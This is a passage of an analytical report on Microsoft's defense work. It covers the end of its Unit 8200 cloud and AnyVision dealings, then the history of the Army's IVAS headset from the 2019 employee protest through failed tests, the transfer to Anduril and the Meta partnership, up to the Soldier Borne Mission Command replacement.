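| What Microsoft controlled | A minority of the shares | The servers and software |
| What the review found | Use at border crossings, but no breach | Use that broke the terms of service |
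| What Microsoft ended | Its shareholding | Some storage and AI services |
| What the military lost | Nothing that is publicly known | Those services, but reportedly no data |
| Supplier afterward | AnyVision, as far as is known | Amazon, according to the reported plan |

The AnyVision sale could hardly have affected the checkpoints. AnyVision owned the software and stayed in business, and its customers had no contract with Microsoft to lose. Unless AnyVision bought back the shares itself, the sale didn't take money out of the company. Selling protected Microsoft's reputation but gave up whatever influence it had over AnyVision.

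By the time Microsoft suspended services the military was using, Unit 8200 appears to have moved its archive of calls out of the Netherlands. The move apparently came within days of the August investigation, according to The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off and lost nothing, Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

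Those officials had reason to play down the damage. The unit lost a system that Microsoft's engineers had helped adapt to its needs, and moving thousands of terabytes takes time and money. But one source familiar with the project had said that the unit could have bought its own servers for much less than it cost to use Microsoft's, so it may have had options other than another cloud company.

There is no public confirmation that the archive of calls reached Amazon. An Amazon spokesperson told The Guardian that the company did not "have visibility into" what customers run on its cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By that account, Amazon knows as little about its customers' data as Microsoft did, and it may have less freedom than Microsoft to cut off the Israeli government.

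Lawfare described Microsoft's action as a "kill switch" and argued that such switches give technology companies practical power over state surveillance. That power is greatest when a customer can't easily move to another supplier, but this customer had other suppliers and several weeks' warning from press reports.

The suspension cost Microsoft business. In 2023 it had expected the Unit 8200 partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Globes reported that by May 2026, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. When Microsoft appointed a new head for its Israeli business in August, Gilad (2026),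 writing in Globes, described the company as fighting to keep its place in government and defense work.

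## Microsoft hands its Army headset program to Anduril, 2018 to 2026

Microsoft began developing a battlefield headset for the US Army in 2018, using technology from its HoloLens goggles. Some employees asked the company to cancel the contract in 2019, and it refused. In 2025 Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment. By then the Army had bought nearly 10,000 headsets, which it has since decided not to issue to troops.

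Poor test results and Microsoft's retreat from making headsets explain the handover much better than employees' objections do. It can look like a delayed victory for those employees because Microsoft eventually gave up the work they had opposed.

### What soldiers were meant to see

HoloLens has see-through lenses that overlay computer images on the wearer's view, a technique called augmented reality. The Army's version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), added thermal and low-light cameras, a compass and mapping software. The soldier also carried a small computer, a radio and three batteries. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a wireless link that would send the picture from a soldier's rifle sight to the headset. The Army wanted squads to train, rehearse and fight with the same device.

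In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth about $480 million to develop prototype headsets for the Army. Gizmodo reported that the Army could eventually take up to 100,000 devices, and that using them in live combat would go beyond the military's earlier use of HoloLens for training.

In March 2021, the Army followed the prototype contract with a production deal worth up to $21.88 billion, according to MeriTalk. The deal was an other transaction agreement with a ceiling about 45 times the prototype contract's value. The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets but had not committed to spending the full amount.

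### The letter of February 2019

On February 22, 2019, Microsoft Workers 4 Good published an open letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. More than 50 employees signed it that day (O'Brien, 2019, *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*), out of about 130,000 at the company. At Google, about 4,000 people had signed the letter against Project Maven a year earlier.

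Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019) lists the letter's three demands:

- cancel the IVAS contract;
- stop developing all weapons technology, and publish a use policy that makes this commitment clear;
- appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy.

The signers wrote that IVAS "is designed to help people kill" and would make war resemble a video game, further distancing soldiers from the bloodshed. Some people who had helped develop HoloLens hadn't known Microsoft might use it this way. The signers also argued that Microsoft's existing AI ethics review was not "robust enough to prevent weapons development", according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*.

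The headset was closer to a weapon than the software Google supplied for Maven. The contract's stated objective included "increased lethality", and the headset was supposed to connect to a rifle sight. Microsoft could have argued that the headset was not itself a weapon and might prevent mistaken shootings by showing soldiers where their own side was.

Nadella rejected the demand to cancel the contract, arguing at the Mobile World Congress trade show that Microsoft had a duty to support the government, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Employees Protest US Army Contract*. Four months after the letter, Microsoft imposed ethical conditions on its investment in the surveillance technology company AnyVision, while it kept building combat equipment for the Army. Two years after the letter, it accepted the much larger production deal.

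### What the tests found

Problems with the headset emerged soon after the production award. Soldiers who tried it in 2021 had "slightly negative to neutral opinions" of it, according to Pentagon testers quoted by Janes. The software sometimes crashed, and the planned changes included narrowing the field of view from 80 to 70 degrees. The Army postponed its main field trial from September 2021 to May 2022 so that Microsoft could fix the problems.

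The Pentagon's inspector general criticized the program before that trial. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers about the headset but had never decided how favorable their answers needed to be. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. The Army called this "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. The Army was right that it was unlikely to lose the whole sum, which was a ceiling, but the concern about whether soldiers would use the headset was correct. Congress held back $350 million for headsets until the Army finished the trial.

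In May and June 2022, an infantry company tested the first production version of IVAS at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. It carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its usual equipment, and soldiers fired on three ranges by day and night with each set of equipment. DOT&E found that the company was more successful in its missions with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.

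Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea, dizziness, eyestrain or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours.

Soldiers also complained of poor visibility in low light, limited peripheral vision and difficulty shooting. Some could not tell friend from foe, though the device was meant to improve their awareness of the battlefield. They preferred their existing night-vision goggles and the handheld system they used for maps and messages.

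The reliability results were mixed. In March 2022, a prototype met the Army's requirement for the average time between failures that stopped the whole system, but the version in the main trial did worse. The average time between failures of an essential function had not improved over three successive versions. DOT&E's public summary doesn't give the times, and the Army restricted access to the 79-page report on the trial.

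### Three versions, all shelved

After the trial, the Army kept buying headsets while Microsoft improved the sensors and developed a more comfortable design.

| Version | Number | Main changes | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | About 5,000 | First production model | In storage |
| 1.1 | About 5,000 | Better low-light sensor | In storage |
| 1.2 | 400 set aside for the successor program | New shape; field of view cut from 70 to 60 degrees | The Army canceled production and is using these units to help design a replacement |

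Two infantry squads tried version 1.2 of the headset at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, in August 2024. According to DOT&E, the Army at the time planned a fuller assessment for spring 2025 and hoped to start issuing the headsets late that year.

GAO concluded in its 2026 review of weapons programs that the redesigned headset, version 1.2, did not adequately fix the poor performance in low light or the extra weight on the helmet. GAO also faulted the Army for producing version 1.1 without first testing it under realistic operational conditions. Carmen Malone, who audits Pentagon purchasing programs for the inspector general, told Congress that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt "immature technologies", Task & Purpose reported.

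Cost was another obstacle. For fiscal 2025 the Army asked Congress for $255 million to buy IVAS equipment, including 3,162 displays, according to DefenseScoop. That is about $80,000 per display, and at that price the planned 121,500 headsets would have cost almost $10 billion. In 2026 an Army spokesperson said the headsets were unaffordable to produce at scale, according to Legis1, which cited Task & Purpose.

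The program cost about $1.8 billion in total, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). That is roughly 8% of the ceiling announced in 2021, so Microsoft gave up a much smaller business than the ceiling implied.

### Anduril takes over

In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to approve a novation, which would transfer the contract to Anduril. Breaking Defense reported that the Army was already considering a new competition for a follow-on headset because of the delays. If Microsoft had stayed, it might soon have had to compete for the work again.

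The Army approved the transfer in April. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, had said Microsoft would hand over "employees, hardware, IP, facilities, everything", according to Breaking Defense. Anduril became responsible for developing the hardware and software, producing the headsets and meeting the delivery schedule.

Microsoft no longer had to build the headset, but it could still earn money from Anduril's military AI work through its cloud business. The companies agreed that Azure would be Anduril's preferred cloud for AI work, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Founder’s Defense Company is Taking Over Microsoft’s Military AR Headset Project*.

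In Microsoft's public explanation, Robin Seiler, the vice president in charge of mixed reality, said the company had worked with soldiers to develop "a product that soldiers love" and was excited to combine its strengths with Anduril's. The statement, quoted in Defence Blog's *Anduril, Microsoft expand collaboration on IVAS project*, is hard to reconcile with the test results. Seiler did not mention the headset's problems or explain why Microsoft wanted someone else to run the program.

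Anduril's reasons were clearer. It already supplied IVAS with software based on Lattice, its platform for combining data from sensors and machines. Defense One's *With IVAS takeover, Anduril looks to build out human-machine ‘ecosystem’* (2025) described the headset as a key way for soldiers to control Anduril's drones and see the data they collect. Luckey, who was known for designing virtual reality headsets, called the takeover "deeply personal".

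Anduril had a working production line only briefly. The Army canceled the assessment of version 1.2 in the same month it approved the transfer, and it stopped all further production. It also renamed the follow-on program Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Anduril mainly gained experience, staff and a good position to compete for the replacement.

### Why Microsoft gave up the headset

Microsoft had stopped producing HoloLens 2, its commercial headset, in October 2024, four months before it asked to transfer the Army contract, and had announced no successor. IVAS had started as a military version of a product that Microsoft also sold to businesses. Without that product, the company would have had to keep a specialized hardware team largely for the Army, which disliked the results and was considering other suppliers.

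This explanation is an inference from the order of events, since Seiler did not give it. Microsoft could reasonably have decided that cloud computing was a better military business than headsets without changing its mind about working for the Army.

The timing gives less support to the 2019 letter as an explanation for the transfer. Microsoft transferred the program six years after receiving the letter, and in between it took on a contract with a ceiling 45 times as high as the earlier one's. The letter may have made some engineers reluctant to work on IVAS, but there is no public evidence that this slowed the project or influenced the transfer. The letter also made the broader demand that Microsoft stop developing weapons technology, but Microsoft did not present the transfer as a decision to do so.

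A headset that soldiers liked would have been the best test, because Microsoft would then have had to choose between its employees' objections and a profitable order for tens of thousands of devices. Nadella's answer in 2019 suggests that it would have taken the order, but the headset failed before Microsoft had to choose.

The protesters did not get what they wanted from the transfer either. It moved the work to Anduril, whose main business is military equipment and whose founder was eager to continue. Staff who moved with the program could keep working on it, and the Army kept looking for a headset that would make its soldiers more lethal.

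### Luckey and Meta work together again

Luckey founded Oculus VR, a maker of virtual reality headsets, and sold it to Facebook for billions of dollars. Facebook later fired him, and he founded Anduril in 2017. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, kept developing consumer headsets, while Anduril built military systems.

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military and espionage uses of Llama, its family of AI models that anyone can download. The exception allowed US national security agencies and their contractors, including Anduril, to use the models, while the general ban stayed in the license.

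The ban was hard to enforce because Meta can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The exception therefore mattered more to American contractors, who needed permission to use Llama openly in government work, than to anyone willing to ignore the license.

In May 2025, Meta agreed to develop military headsets with Anduril. The companies planned to build them for the program that Anduril had just taken over from Microsoft, according to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025). This goes further than licensing a general-purpose model, because Meta is helping to design equipment specifically for soldiers.

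The partnership also lets Anduril adapt the displays Meta already develops for consumer glasses without paying for all of the research itself. By September 2025, Meta was on Anduril's team for the Army's new competition. Luckey joked that month that some of Anduril's investors had seen its headset work as a continuation of his rivalry with Meta, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025).

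### The replacement in 2026

In 2025, the Army gave Anduril $159 million and Rivet, a start-up in Washington, DC, $195 million to develop SBMC prototypes. It also chose the American subsidiary of the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems. The subsidiary, now called Twenty-Six Defense, showed a headset with night vision and augmented reality in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). By then, Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes and was developing smart glasses (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*).

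Anduril's first design also uses glasses, which it developed with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley. The display weighs about 110 grams. Anduril reduced some tasks on the old headset from 21 button presses to two. Army Rangers tested the glasses in the summer of 2026, but the company was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish their comments. Luckey had said a year earlier that nobody was getting sick from Anduril's hardware in normal use, but the Army has not published test results that could confirm this.

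Night vision is still a problem. The first design has a bar of sensors that folds down over the glasses after dark, and Anduril doesn't think this is the right solution. It is replacing the bar with digital displays closer to the eye and will deliver 170 prototypes of the new version. Testing is due to start in early 2027. The Army could choose a design for production in fiscal 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). That would be about ten years after Microsoft won the first contract.

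Congress is wary of repeating the experience. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program* reported that a House subcommittee has proposed asking GAO to examine how the Army is buying the new system.

The replacement may also be closer to a weapon than the headset Microsoft's employees protested against. Luckey wants soldiers to use it to control drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking a target. Microsoft was already moving in this direction, since the 2024 trial of version 1.2 examined whether its network could support robots. Unlike Microsoft, Anduril has a commercial reason to connect such machines to the headset, because it makes them.
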